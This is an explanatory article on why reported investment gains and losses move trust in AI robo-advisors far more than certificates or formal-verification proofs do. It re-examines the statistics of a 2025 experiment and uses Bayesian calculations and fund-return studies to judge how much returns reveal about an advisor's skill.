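# Outcome bias in trust in AI investment advisors: why gains and losses move trust more than certificates and proofs

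## What a client can know about an AI investment advisor

A robo-advisor is software that recommends or makes investments for a client with little or no human involvement. Clients can judge it by the money it makes or loses for them, or by information about its quality, such as a certificate from an outside body or a mathematical proof that the software behaves as specified. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of both kinds of information on 520 people in an imagined investment. A reported gain or loss strongly affected trust, while the certificate and the proof hardly affected it.

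In a vignette experiment, people respond to an imagined situation whose details the researchers vary at random. In this one, the gap in trust between people who read of a gain and people who read of a loss was d = 1.25. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of individual answers around their average). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Whether the participants were making a mistake depends on what a client can know.

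### What the software does and what the client sees

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investment advisers, including automated ones. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers, the client usually starts with an online questionnaire about goals, investment horizon, income, other assets and tolerance for risk, and the program uses the answers to build and manage a portfolio. *Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the steps in between, which are fairly standard. An algorithm sorts the client into a risk category, and the program fills that category's model portfolio with exchange-traded funds (funds that hold a basket of shares or bonds and trade like a single share). It then invests new contributions and rebalances the portfolio, which means that when shares have risen enough to take up more of it than planned, the program sells some and buys whatever has fallen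 behind. Some US platforms also offer tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments that have lost value so that the client can set the losses against taxable gains.

The ten biggest robo-advisors managed over $350 billion for more than 6.7 million clients in August 2024, according to Forbes figures cited in *The CoinAlg Bind* (2026). A newer kind of advisor runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away* (Cohen, 2026) describes one that the Chicago firm M1 launched in October 2026. It works from the client's live account data, and no employee writes or alters the advice. It cannot place trades, so the client has to act on each recommendation, whereas the imaginary advisor in the 2025 experiment invested the money itself. Looser uses of AI are even more common. In recent surveys compiled in *Generative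 AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026), 54 to 70 percent of investors had used AI for investment information or financial decisions.

The client mainly sees the portfolio and its value. Most robo-advisors rely on proprietary models, and *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) concludes that investors therefore cannot readily check whether the recommendations reflect their stated objectives. Providers also differ in how they turn answers into risk categories and categories into portfolios, and according to *Agentic AI* they differ by more than portfolio theory can explain. A client who gave the same answers to another firm might well get a different portfolio.

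The SEC (2023) charged the US robo-advisor Betterment with misstatements about its tax-loss harvesting between 2016 and 2019, and Betterment paid a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that the firm had changed how often its software scanned accounts without disclosing it, and that two coding errors had kept the program from harvesting losses for some clients. Together with an undisclosed programming constraint, these faults cost more than 25,000 accounts about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly $160 per account. Few clients could have noticed a sum that small among the ordinary ups and downs of a portfolio, so returns give almost no warning of this kind of fault.

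### Trust, trustworthiness and cues

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when that individual faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Investing fits this definition because nobody knows next year's prices and the client's savings are at stake. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behavior. The two usually go together, but a client may trust an advisor and still invest very little with it because they need the money for a house next spring.

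Trustworthiness is how well the advisor actually meets the client's standards, whatever the client believes. This definition comes from the Trustworthiness Assessment Model in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025). In this model, a person's standards are like a list of requirements. These lists differ, so the same system can be trustworthy for one person and not for another. In the paper's example, a novice might accept a diagnostic system that is right 85 percent of the time, while an expert who does better than that unaided would want 95 percent. Likewise, a portfolio that can drop by a fifth in a bad year might suit a 30-year-old but be wrong for someone about to retire.

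People can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues such as a past return, a seal, a test result, the logo of a well-known bank, or even the look of the app. Schlicker and colleagues argue that a cue leads to an accurate judgment only if it is available, it is relevant (meaning it actually goes along with trustworthiness), and the person notices it and uses it properly.

A report showing that an advisor matched portfolios to clients' risk tolerance in 99.9 percent of test cases is relevant to anyone who cares about that match. It helps a client only if the firm publishes it and the client notices it, understands the figure and gives it a sensible weight. Clients are unlikely to notice it if it sits behind a small link at the bottom of a page. A return appears on the first screen and everyone knows that more is better, so only its relevance is in doubt. The position is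 nearly the reverse for a mathematical proof, which is clearly relevant but hard for clients to find, understand and weigh. Laypeople also tend to give more weight to a small sample of personal experiences with a system than to the results of large-scale testing, a pattern Schlicker and colleagues draw from several earlier experiments.

Schlicker and colleagues class a certificate as a "secondary cue", one that comes from somebody else's assessment of the system and reflects that assessor's standards. A certifier may care about data protection and documentation when the client cares about fees, so the client has to judge the certifier as well as the advisor. A secondary cue can also be false, as the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal were.

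A client can therefore weigh every available cue correctly and still be wrong. Schlicker and colleagues call such a judgment justified but not accurate. For example, as long as Betterment's clients saw no sign of the coding errors, they had no particular reason to doubt the tax service, but their confidence in it was still misplaced.

Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's trustworthiness, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See give an example of each from outside finance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. The harm is less visible with financial advice. Schreibelmayr, Moradbakhti and Mara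 (2023) point out in *First impressions of a financial AI assistant* that people who trust an incompetent or ill-intentioned advisor too much may make bad decisions by relying on it, while people who distrust a good one miss the benefits or have to spend other resources to get the same result.

### Testing, certification and formal verification

Firms mostly check their software by running it on a number of cases and seeing whether it does what they intended. M1's founder, Brian Barnes, told Cohen that the firm scores the answers of every new model or version for accuracy, suitability and compliance, and keeps monitoring it after release.

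Testing can cover only a small fraction of the answers clients might give. A questionnaire with ten questions and five possible answers to each allows 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, different sets of answers, and ten thousand test cases cover about 0.1% of them. Suppose the software goes wrong for one set of answers in 100,000. Ten thousand randomly drawn cases will miss the fault about nine times out of ten. With millions of clients, somebody will eventually run into it.

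In certification, an independent body examines the system, or the way the firm developed it, and states that it meets certain standards. How informative this statement is depends on those standards and on how thorough the examination was, and the examination may itself consist largely of tests. In their experiment, Tausch and colleagues used a certificate in the name of the AI.Lab of TÜV, a German certification organisation best known for checking cars. The AI.Lab exists but was not yet certifying AI systems. The researchers told participants that the certificate attested to standards and appropriate processes but did not ensure that the advisor functioned correctly.

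Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every permitted input. Instead of trying out examples, engineers express both the system and the property as logical formulas, and a specialised program, the solver, works out whether the property always holds. The main part of the property that Tausch and colleagues use as their illustration is this:

For every client x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))

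The arrow means "if the first is true, then so is the second". x is any complete set of answers a client might give, and f(x) is the portfolio the advisor recommends from those answers. Someone has to define the two labels exactly before any proof can start. "RiskAverse" might mean that the client picked one of the two most cautious answers to a certain question, and "LowRisk" might mean that no more than 30 percent of the portfolio is in shares.

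The solver searches for a client who breaks the rule, an x who is risk-averse and for whom f(x) is not low-risk. If it establishes that no such x exists, it has proved that the advisor follows the rule. If it finds one, it returns that client as a counterexample, which shows the engineers which answers produce the wrong recommendation. The counterexample might be a cautious 25-year-old with a high income and forty years until retirement, for whom the advisor's calculation gave the long horizon more weight than the caution. The engineers correct the software and run the solver again. The computation is heavy, and for a large neural network the solver may run out of time before it finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

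Tausch and colleagues describe the reliability that a proof offers as absolute, which is true only for the property proved. The property in the line above is narrow. It places no restriction on what the advisor does with clients who are not risk-averse. A low-risk portfolio with needlessly high fees satisfies it, and so does one that counts as "low-risk" under a definition no sensible person would accept. The proof also covers only the version of the software that the engineers modelled, so a later change of the kind Betterment made would require a new proof.

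Most importantly, the formula relates a client's answers to a recommended portfolio and contains no market prices, so a client can't use it to predict returns. In a year when bonds and shares fall together, an advisor with a flawless proof will give its cautious clients a low-risk portfolio, as promised, and they will lose money. Proofs, certificates, seals and stated accuracy figures can together be called quality information. They describe the advisor, and a client can't use any of them to learn what the market will do.

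### When a result is evidence

An investment return depends on both the advisor's decisions and the market. Part of it comes from skill and part from luck, and the figure the client sees does not show how much comes from each.

Outcome bias is rating the same decision higher after a good outcome than after a bad one, even though the outcome adds nothing relevant about the decision's quality. Decision quality means how good a decision was given what the decision-maker could know at the time. For example, a couple planning a garden party see a forecast with a 5 percent chance of rain and decide not to hire a tent, but it pours. The couple knew the same odds whether or not it rained, so guests who call the decision careless but would have called it sensible on a dry afternoon show outcome bias.

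Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated outcome bias with medical decisions and gambles in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, but they note that taking results into account is not in itself an error. Someone who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably infer something from how things turned out. After a space-shuttle accident, for example, it makes sense to suspect that somebody decided badly. People can also learn about the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone who knows nothing about the share of red cards in a deck learns something about it from each card they draw, while someone who knows the deck is ordinary and puts each card back learns nothing.

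The client of a robo-advisor cannot see how it works, so a gain or a loss may well carry some information about its quality, and it can be reasonable to trust the advisor a little more after a good year. How far trust should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the advisor is good divided by its probability if the advisor is poor. At a ratio of 1, the result is worthless as evidence and any change in trust is outcome bias. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the larger the change a client can justify. A strong reaction to a gain or a loss is therefore biased only if it is stronger than the result warrants.

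Barnes makes the distinction between decision and outcome from the seller's side. Barnes told Cohen that the firm is accountable if the advice was wrong because the firm failed the client, whereas "'The investment went down' is investing." The distinction is logically sound, but an incompetent advisor could say the same after every loss, and a client who sees the loss but not the reasoning behind the advice can't easily tell whether the advisor is competent.

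## The robo-advisor experiment that compared results with certificates and proofs

Participants in the experiment by Tausch and colleagues were in much the same position as a client who sees a loss but not the reasoning that led to it. The researchers ran the experiment online between December 17, 2024 and January 6, 2025, and released their paper in September 2025. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, so it is clear that most of their predictions about certificates and proofs failed.

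The researchers recruited 533 people living in Germany through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded six who did not finish and seven who failed a control question. The remaining 520 were 35 years old on average and about equally divided between men and women, and a little over half worked full time. Each received €3.07.

### Four advisors and two endings

Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and wanted to invest some of it through an online bank called FinAid. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four advisors. Three groups got the same robo-advisor, FinBot, but different information about its quality.

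- The first group (129 people) read a short introduction to FinBot and nothing about its quality.
- The second (130) read about the TÜV certificate, including the disclaimer that it did not ensure correct functioning.
- The third (133) read that FinBot's correct functioning had a mathematical proof behind it, so that it "reliably delivers the results it is supposed to deliver". The text added that the proof did not ensure standards and appropriate processes.
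- The fourth (128) got a human advisor, Holger Müller, a trained banker with a certificate from the Chamber of Industry and Commerce.

The wording for the third group overstated what a real proof would justify, because it promised "formal guarantees" of correct functioning in general rather than of one stated property. If this overstatement affected trust, it should have increased it.

The advisor then asked participants about their financial experience and investment preferences in a simulated chat. It presented a portfolio of government bonds, real estate funds, shares and cryptocurrencies as if tailored to each participant, but everyone saw the same description. This may have made the proof less convincing to cautious people in the third group. The proof was meant to show that FinBot took their preferences into account, yet it offered them cryptocurrencies just after they had told it that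 they disliked risk. Participants rated the portfolio's risk at 6.35 on average on a scale from 1 to 11, and those who thought it riskier tended to trust their advisor less (a correlation of −0.48). The paper does not report whether cautious people in the third group were especially sceptical.

Participants then decided how much of the €100,000 to hand over. The rest would go into a savings account that lost value through inflation and costs. After that, they filled in the questionnaires on trust and related attitudes for the first time.

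Finally, participants learned how the investment had done after five years. Half read that the advisor had made 10 percent a year, and the other half that it had lost 3 percent a year. Compounded, that is a gain of 61 percent or a loss of 14 percent. On the average investment of about €55,500, this would have meant gaining roughly €33,900 or losing €7,800. Participants also read that the gain came from a favorable market and a successful investment strategy, or that the loss came from an unfavorable market and an unsuccessful strategy. They then answered the questions on trust, mistrust and dependability again.

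### Trust before the result

These are the averages for the four advisors before anyone had heard about a gain or a loss:

| | No quality information | Certified | Verified | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| "Mistrust" (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 3.93 | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Sense of how the advisor works (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
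| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Tausch and colleagues predicted that trust would be lowest for the FinBot without quality information, higher for the certified one and highest for the verified one. The averages went in the opposite direction, but the differences were so small that chance could easily explain them. If quality information had no effect, differences at least this large would appear in about half of such experiments (p = .520). The three versions of FinBot did not differ significantly in mistrust or dependability either.

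A non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small to detect an effect. The published means and standard deviations allow a rough check. The verified FinBot scored 0.12 points below the one without quality information, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.34 to +0.10. For the certificate, the interval runs from about −0.31 to +0.11. So for these texts and participants, either kind of information could have raised trust by about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, but probably not by much more. In an earlier experiment, reported in *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), seals also generally did not affect trust in AI systems.

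The quality information did affect one measure, how well participants felt they understood the system. Their average rating of statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works" was 2.95 without quality information and 3.30 with the proof, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Only the difference between these two groups was significant. It suggests that at least some participants read the text about the proof and felt they learned something from it, so inattention alone can't explain why trust did not change.

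It is less clear what participants learned from the text about the proof, which contained very little about how FinBot chooses investments. The scale measures how well people feel they understand the advisor, and participants in the first group had read less about theirs. Tausch and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of a clearer mental model (a person's internal picture of how a system works and what it can do), and suggest that formal verification might help people form one faster. The result could equally reflect a feeling of familiarity from reading an extra paragraph.

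The researchers did not test whether participants understood what a formal proof guarantees. Their control question asked only who had put together and managed the portfolio. They acknowledge that formal verification is mathematically complex and little known, and that they did not explain it at length. Participants' understanding could matter a great deal. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' mathematical arguments into a formal language and checks them by computer. When the tool displayed a proof as verified, students who had doubted it did not immediately become more confident. Their confidence rose substantially once they had checked that each formal step matched what they had meant. A bank's client has no steps to check and would have to take the word "proven" on trust.

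### What "mistrust" probably measured

The "mistrust" scores look odd next to the trust scores. Average trust was 3.13, slightly above the middle of the scale, yet average mistrust was high, at 3.95. The correlation between the two was only −0.27, much weaker than we would expect if they were opposites.

The likely explanation is that the "mistrust" score is the vigilance score under another name. The researchers took their trust questions from the Trust in AI Scale, which their co-author Magdalena Wischnewski had developed with two colleagues. According to *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)*, the scale has six parts, none of them called mistrust: ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness, vigilance and global trust. The robo-advisor paper lists the same six parts among its measures and no separate questionnaire for mistrust. The development study also found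 that vigilance had a weaker connection with older trust questionnaires than global trust did, which fits the low correlation here. The level of the mistrust score also fits the vigilance scores in another experiment on certified AI, summarised in OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, where the average was 3.67 with a certificate and 3.87 without one.

If this is right, the high vigilance scores are not alarming. Vigilance is closer to watching the advisor than to believing that it is bad, and a sensible client can watch an advisor they trust. People who scored higher on vigilance invested only slightly less. Vigilance explained 3 percent of the variation in the sums invested, compared with 24 percent for trust.

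### Trust after a gain or a loss

Reading about the result had a much larger effect. The gap in trust was d = 1.25, which means that a random person who had read about a gain would report more trust than one who had read about a loss about four times out of five. The paper does not give the two averages, but the effect size and the overall spread of answers imply about 3.5 after a gain and 2.5 after a loss on a five-point scale. The three versions of FinBot had differed by at most 0.12 points. Scores for "mistrust" were about half a point lower after a gain than after a loss (d = −0.66).

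The largest gap was in dependability, at d = 1.36. Before the result, the average rating across all 520 people was 4.50 on a seven-point scale. Afterwards, it was 4.91 among those who had read of a gain and 3.42 among those who had read of a loss. The gain group ended 0.41 points above the starting average and the loss group 1.08 points below it, more than two and a half times as far.

These two figures are approximate because the paper does not report separate starting averages for the people who later read of a gain and those who later read of a loss. But the fall was larger than the rise, whatever those averages were. Each group had 260 people, so an equal rise and fall would have left the overall average at 4.50, but it dropped to 4.16. Trust also dropped overall, from 3.13 to 2.99, so the loss seems to have affected it more than the gain did.

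This is striking because the gain was over four times as large as the loss in money. Tausch and colleagues had expected something like this, and cite earlier psychological work which found that bad events generally affect people more than good ones. A simpler explanation is that participants expected a positive return. Someone who expects an advisor to make 5 percent a year would see 10 percent as 5 points better than expected and −3 percent as 8 points worse. The paper contains no measure of what participants expected. There was also no group that answered the questions twice without hearing a result, so part of the overall drop could be a general drift in the answers.

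One item on the dependability scale may also measure the investment result rather than trust in the advisor. The scale comes from the User Experience Questionnaire, a standard survey about software products, and asks people to place the advisor between four pairs of opposites. The HRI Scale Database's *User Experience Questionnaire* (2025) lists them as obstructive or supportive, unpredictable or predictable, secure or not secure, and "meets expectations" or "does not meet expectations". Someone who has just read that their savings shrank for five years can tick "does not meet expectations" to describe what happened, without concluding anything about the advisor's quality. But at least some of the other answers must have changed too, because the gap of 1.49 points is an average over four items. To produce that gap alone, this item would have had to move by almost six points, the full width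 of the scale.

After learning the result, participants also indicated on a five-point scale, from none of their money to all of it, how much they would leave with the advisor for further investment. The paper does not report their answers. The experiment therefore shows that an imagined loss changes what people say about an advisor, but not whether it would lead them to withdraw their money.

### Did a certificate or a proof make the loss worse?

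A seal can raise expectations that the product fails to meet. Tausch and colleagues predicted that a certified FinBot would lose more trust after a loss than a FinBot without quality information, and that a verified one would lose the most. A client who took "proven" to mean "will make money" would feel let down, even though the proof did not concern returns.

The evidence for such a backlash is weak. Among the 260 people who read of a loss, the drop in trust differed between the four advisors when the researchers tested them together (p = .038, with the type of advisor explaining about 3 percent of the variation). But when they compared the advisors pair by pair, they found no significant difference between any two. They also found no sign that changes in mistrust or dependability differed between the advisors.

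Tausch and colleagues suggest that trust in the human advisor may have fallen most. If so, the pattern has little to do with certificates or proofs for software, since the prediction concerned the versions of FinBot. Trust in the human advisor also had more room to fall because it started highest. One result just under the usual threshold of .05 is weak evidence, given about 65 people per group and three outcomes tested.

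### Did people invest more with the verified advisor?

The paper's full title asks whether formal verification is irrelevant for trust "yet decisive for investment behavior". The second half is based on the median investment, which was €65,000 for the verified FinBot and €50,000 for both the certified one and the one without quality information. The most common answer was also higher with the proof, at €80,000 instead of €50,000. Tausch and colleagues call these differences "strong descriptive hints" of an effect.

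The researchers' own tests do not support this. Mean investment did not differ significantly between the three versions (p = .538). Because the amounts were far from normally distributed, the researchers also ran a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everyone by the amount they invested and compares the groups' average ranks. It found no significant difference either (p = .417). The average ranks were 187, 197 and 205 out of 392. This means that a random person from the verified group invested more than a random person from the group without quality information about 55 times out of 100, compared with 50 for an even chance.

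The gap between the medians looks large mainly because people favor round numbers. Participants could enter any amount, but their answers clustered at sums such as €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000, so the median can jump when hardly anyone changes their answer. Suppose 101 people invest, 51 of them €50,000 or less and the other 50 at least €65,000. The median is the 51st answer, €50,000. If one person switches from €50,000 to €65,000, the median rises to €65,000, while the mean rises by only about €150.

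The means are a better guide here. On average, people invested about €4,300 more with the verified FinBot than with the one that had no quality information, a difference of around 0.14 standard deviations. The amounts varied widely, so the true difference could plausibly be between about €3,000 less and €12,000 more. A worthwhile effect is possible, but these data don't support calling it "decisive". The share of people who invested nothing was also slightly higher with the proof (7.5 percent, or about ten people) than with no quality information (5.4 percent, or about seven).

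Tausch and colleagues nevertheless discuss why a proof might affect investments without affecting trust. They suggest, as one possible interpretation, that seals influence people unconsciously, so that people act on them without reporting more trust in a questionnaire. They want to test this with measures such as eye-tracking. It would be worth testing if a larger experiment found a difference in investments, but at present there may be no difference to explain.

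The paper reports a significant difference between the human advisor and the robo-advisors (p = .017, d = 0.27 in favor of the human). According to the text, the test compared the human with all three versions of FinBot together, which would involve 520 people. But the reported statistics fit a comparison of 257 people, exactly the size of the human group plus the group whose FinBot came without quality information. The averages also fit this smaller comparison. The human received about €8,000 more than that version of FinBot (roughly 0.26 standard deviations), but only about €5,600 more than the three versions together (0.18). The result therefore probably shows that people gave more money to a certified human than to a robo-advisor whose quality they knew nothing about, which is weaker evidence of a general preference for humans.

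### Why the effects are hard to compare

The experiment supports the claim that these particular results changed trust (d = 1.25), while these particular certificate and proof texts did not (d almost zero). There are several problems with concluding more broadly that people care about results and ignore quality.

One limitation is that the researchers compared good results with bad ones, but compared favorable information about quality only with no information. No group read that FinBot had failed TÜV's inspection, or that the solver had found clients for whom it recommended the wrong portfolio. Such news might well have reduced trust sharply. A fairer comparison would have tested "passed" against "failed" as well as a gain against a loss. Better still, it could have included a group that heard nothing about the result, to separate the effect of the gain from that of the loss.

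The strength of the information was also arbitrary. Five years at plus 10 percent is very different from five years at minus 3 percent, and if the researchers had chosen 4 and 3 percent, the gap in trust would presumably have been much smaller. The certificate was weak by design, since it came with a disclaimer that it did not ensure correct functioning. The proof had a disclaimer as well. There is no common unit for comparing the strength of a certificate with that of a return, so the ratio between the two effects would change with the wording and numbers.

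The order of events may also have contributed to the difference. Participants read about the certificate or the proof before the chat, the portfolio and the investment decision. They read about the gain or loss near the end, then answered the same trust questions a second time. The result was fresh in their minds, and some may have guessed that the researchers expected a change. Researchers could measure the effect of the order by showing some participants the result first and the certificate last.

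The participants' money was also imaginary, from an imaginary inheritance, so they could neither gain nor lose by their choice. Tausch and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of the study, because trust matters most when something is at stake, and people risking their own savings might study a certificate more carefully. They reply that the large effect of the investment result shows that the imagined scenario could work. This is partly true, but it is easier to imagine being annoyed by a loss than to imagine reading the details of a certificate.

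The researchers announced a follow-up to address several of these problems. They plan to add incentives that simulate real stakes, measure investments in a way that leaves less room for scattered answers, and explain formal verification at greater length. As of early December 2026, neither the follow-up nor a journal version of the original paper appears to have come out.

A related experiment did pay people for careful judgments, but it leaves the question open. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK look at 15 predictions by an AI system that checks photographs for skin cancer. Mustafa Yalçıner, who worked on the robo-advisor study, also worked on this one, and participants filled in the same Trust in AI Scale. Before seeing the predictions, different groups received different examples and warnings about the system's limits.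 Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how well the system did. The 10% of participants who best estimated its accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw had more influence than the information they received beforehand, but their figures are less clear than the robo-advisor result. The set of cases explained 6.4 percent of the variation in people's trust in individual predictions, and the prior information explained another 5.4 percent. On the Trust in AI Scale, the cases explained only 0.2 percent and the information 2.4 percent. The cases far outweighed the information in explaining how far trust deviated from the system's actual performance, accounting for about 31 percent of the variation on average. Much of that is built into the measure, because actual performance differed between sets, so the deviations would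 have differed even if everyone had given the same ratings. The participants also never learned which predictions were correct, so they had nothing comparable to a reported gain or loss.

### Was the reaction to the result a mistake?

Tausch and colleagues think participants were at least partly mistaking investment success for a sign of trustworthiness. They argue that certification and especially verification are more directly connected with an advisor's overall quality, while many other things influence returns. They see the mistake as a problem because it can lead to overtrust and riskier investments after a gain, and to undertrust after a loss. To counter it, they propose showing clients how other investments did over the same period and what state the economy was in.

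The proposal is sensible, because a client whose portfolio has lost 3 percent a year will think differently about it if comparable portfolios lost 6 percent. But the experiment does not establish outcome bias, because participants who read about a loss also read that the investment strategy had been unsuccessful. Tausch and colleagues stress that participants were also told that the market was a cause, and that trust changed anyway. Even so, participants who believed the text had some reason to trust the advisor less, because it attributed the loss partly to the advisor's strategy.

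"Unsuccessful strategy" may mean that the strategy was bad, or only that it lost money, in which case it restates the result and gives no further reason for distrust. The experiment can't show which meaning people took. That would have required one version in which the market alone was responsible for the loss, and another in which the advisor had made an identifiable error.

Some change in trust could have been reasonable even without the remark about strategy. Whether a full point on a five-point scale is too much depends on how often a good advisor loses 3 percent a year for five years and how often a poor one gains 10 percent a year over the same period.

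## What five years of returns can show about an advisor

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change in belief that a result justifies. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that the advisor is good divided by the probability that it is poor:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A client who thinks an advisor is equally likely to be good or poor starts at odds of 1. A likelihood ratio of 3 would raise those odds to 3, a 75 percent probability that the advisor is good. To work out the ratio, we need to assume how well good and poor advisors perform.

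### Two advisors two points apart

Suppose a good advisor makes 6 percent a year on average and a poor one 4 percent, and the client thinks their advisor is equally likely to be either. Suppose also that the yearly returns of both have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. This is realistic for a portfolio of shares. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) gives monthly figures for the US stock market from 1984 to 2006 that imply about the same yearly standard deviation.

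Good and bad years partly cancel out, so a five-year average varies less than a single year's return. Its standard deviation is 15/√5, or 6.7 points. About two thirds of the time, the good advisor's five-year average will fall between −1 and 13 percent, and the poor advisor's between −3 and 11 percent. The overlap, from −1 to 11 percent, covers most of each range.

If returns follow a bell curve, the relative probability of a result that lies d points from an advisor's expected return is exp(−d²/(2 × 6.7²)). Here are the steps for the two results in the robo-advisor experiment, treated as simple averages:

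| | Gain of 10% a year | Loss of 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the good advisor's 6% | 4 points | 9 points |
| Distance from the poor advisor's 4% | 6 points | 7 points |
| Relative probability if good | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Relative probability if poor | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| Belief that the advisor is good (before: 50%) | 56% | 41% |

Five years of excellent returns should therefore raise this client's confidence that the advisor is good from 50 to 56 percent, and five years of losses should lower it to 41 percent. To become 90 percent sure, the client would need an average gain of about 54 percent a year. If the two advisors' returns are independent, the poor advisor will beat the good one over five years about 42 percent of the time.

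The loss justifies a larger change in trust than the gain because it is further from 5 percent, the midpoint between the two advisors. So it was not in itself irrational for trust to fall more after the loss than it rose after the gain in the experiment.

### If poor advisors are much worse

These results depend heavily on how bad a poor advisor is. If a poor advisor loses 5 percent a year on average instead of making 4, a gain of 10 percent a year is 15 points above its average. The likelihood ratio then rises to about 10, and belief in the good advisor rises to 91 percent. After the loss of 3 percent a year, belief in the good advisor falls to 30 percent.

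A strong reaction is therefore reasonable, but only for a client who thinks that very bad advisors are common. If only one advisor in twenty is that bad, the client starts out 95 percent confident that theirs is not, and the same loss lowers this to 89 percent.

In the experiment by Tausch and colleagues, the gain and loss groups differed in trust by about one point on a scale from 1 to 5, which is a quarter of the scale. If we stretch the scale to run from 0 to 100 percent, the gap is 25 percentage points, though this comparison is crude because trust is not a probability. The justified gap is about 14 points by the first calculation and about 61 by the second. A gap of 25 would be right for someone with the pessimistic but not absurd view that half of all advisors are poor, and that poor advisors make about 2.5 percent a year while good ones make 6.

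### Comparing the advisor with the market

Most of the variation in a portfolio's return comes from the market, and a client can look up how the market did. Suppose that a benchmark portfolio with the same mix of shares and bonds makes 5 percent a year on average. The good advisor then beats it by an average of one percentage point a year, and the poor one falls one point short. Suppose also that the yearly gap between an advisor's return and the benchmark's has a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 15.

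Comparing an advisor's returns with a benchmark can reverse what a gain or loss implies about the advisor. If the advisor lost 3 percent a year while the benchmark lost 6, belief that it is good should rise from 50 to 77 percent. If it gained 10 percent a year while the benchmark gained 13, that belief should fall from 50 to 23 percent. This supports the proposal by Tausch and colleagues to show clients such comparisons.

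A benchmark also shortens the time it takes to detect an edge. By a common rule of thumb, an edge is detectable once it is twice the standard deviation of the average. For an edge of two points, that standard deviation must be one point. This takes 15² = 225 years without a benchmark, when annual returns have a standard deviation of 15 points, and 5² = 25 years with one, when the gap to the benchmark has a standard deviation of 5 points. Even then, the good advisor would pass the test only about half the time. If the gap varies by only 2 points a year, four years are enough, but an advisor that stays so close to the benchmark can hardly be two points better or worse except through its fees.

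The benchmark must carry the same risk as the portfolio. When markets rise, an advisor who puts all of every client's money into shares will usually beat a mix of shares and bonds, even without any skill.

The calculation also assumes that good advisors are ahead by the same amount in every market, which may be wrong. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) shows that success after an early failure is especially impressive if the failure hurts weak performers' chances more than strong performers' chances. Similarly, if poor advisors tend to sell everything in a crash and good ones don't, a client could learn more from one crash than from several calm years.

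### Luck and skill in fund returns

Professional fund managers have long public records, so their returns are a good check on these assumptions. Fama and French studied 3,156 actively managed US share funds between January 1984 and September 2006. They compared each fund with a mixture of passive portfolios with similar exposure to the market, to small companies and to cheap shares. They then removed each fund's average edge over this benchmark and redrew the months at random 10,000 times, to see how much the records of funds with no edge would vary by luck.

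Before expenses, the real records were somewhat more spread out than the simulated ones, so some managers were better than others, but not by much. Fama and French estimate that true skill had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points a year. A manager one standard deviation above the average would therefore be 2.5 points ahead of one equally far below it. The two-point gap in the first calculation is realistic for this group, but the 11-point gap in the second is far too large.

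The typical error in measuring one fund's edge was 3.4 points a year, even though the average fund had a record of more than nine years. If skill varies across funds with a standard deviation of 1.25 points a year, the estimated share of a measured edge that comes from skill is 1.25²/(1.25² + 3.4²), or about 12 percent. So if a typical fund beat its benchmark by 4 points a year before expenses, the best guess is that its manager's skill added about half a point a year.

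After expenses, about 30 percent of the funds had a positive measured edge, but Fama and French conclude that most of these were just lucky. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3 percentage points a year over their time in the sample. But in simulations where every manager had exactly enough skill to cover costs, funds at that rank did even better in about 90 percent of the runs. A few managers probably had more skill than that, but their funds were "indistinguishable from the lucky bad funds" among the top performers.

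Harvey and Liu (2022) found in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* that this test misses skilled managers too often. The random redrawing leaves some funds that have short histories with even fewer months of returns, which produces extreme results by chance and makes real success look less remarkable. An earlier method by Kosowski and colleagues (2006) finds skill too often. After correcting the test, Harvey and Liu found evidence for skill somewhere between the results of the two earlier studies. Skilled managers may therefore be more common than Fama and French thought, but a single fund's returns remain just as noisy.

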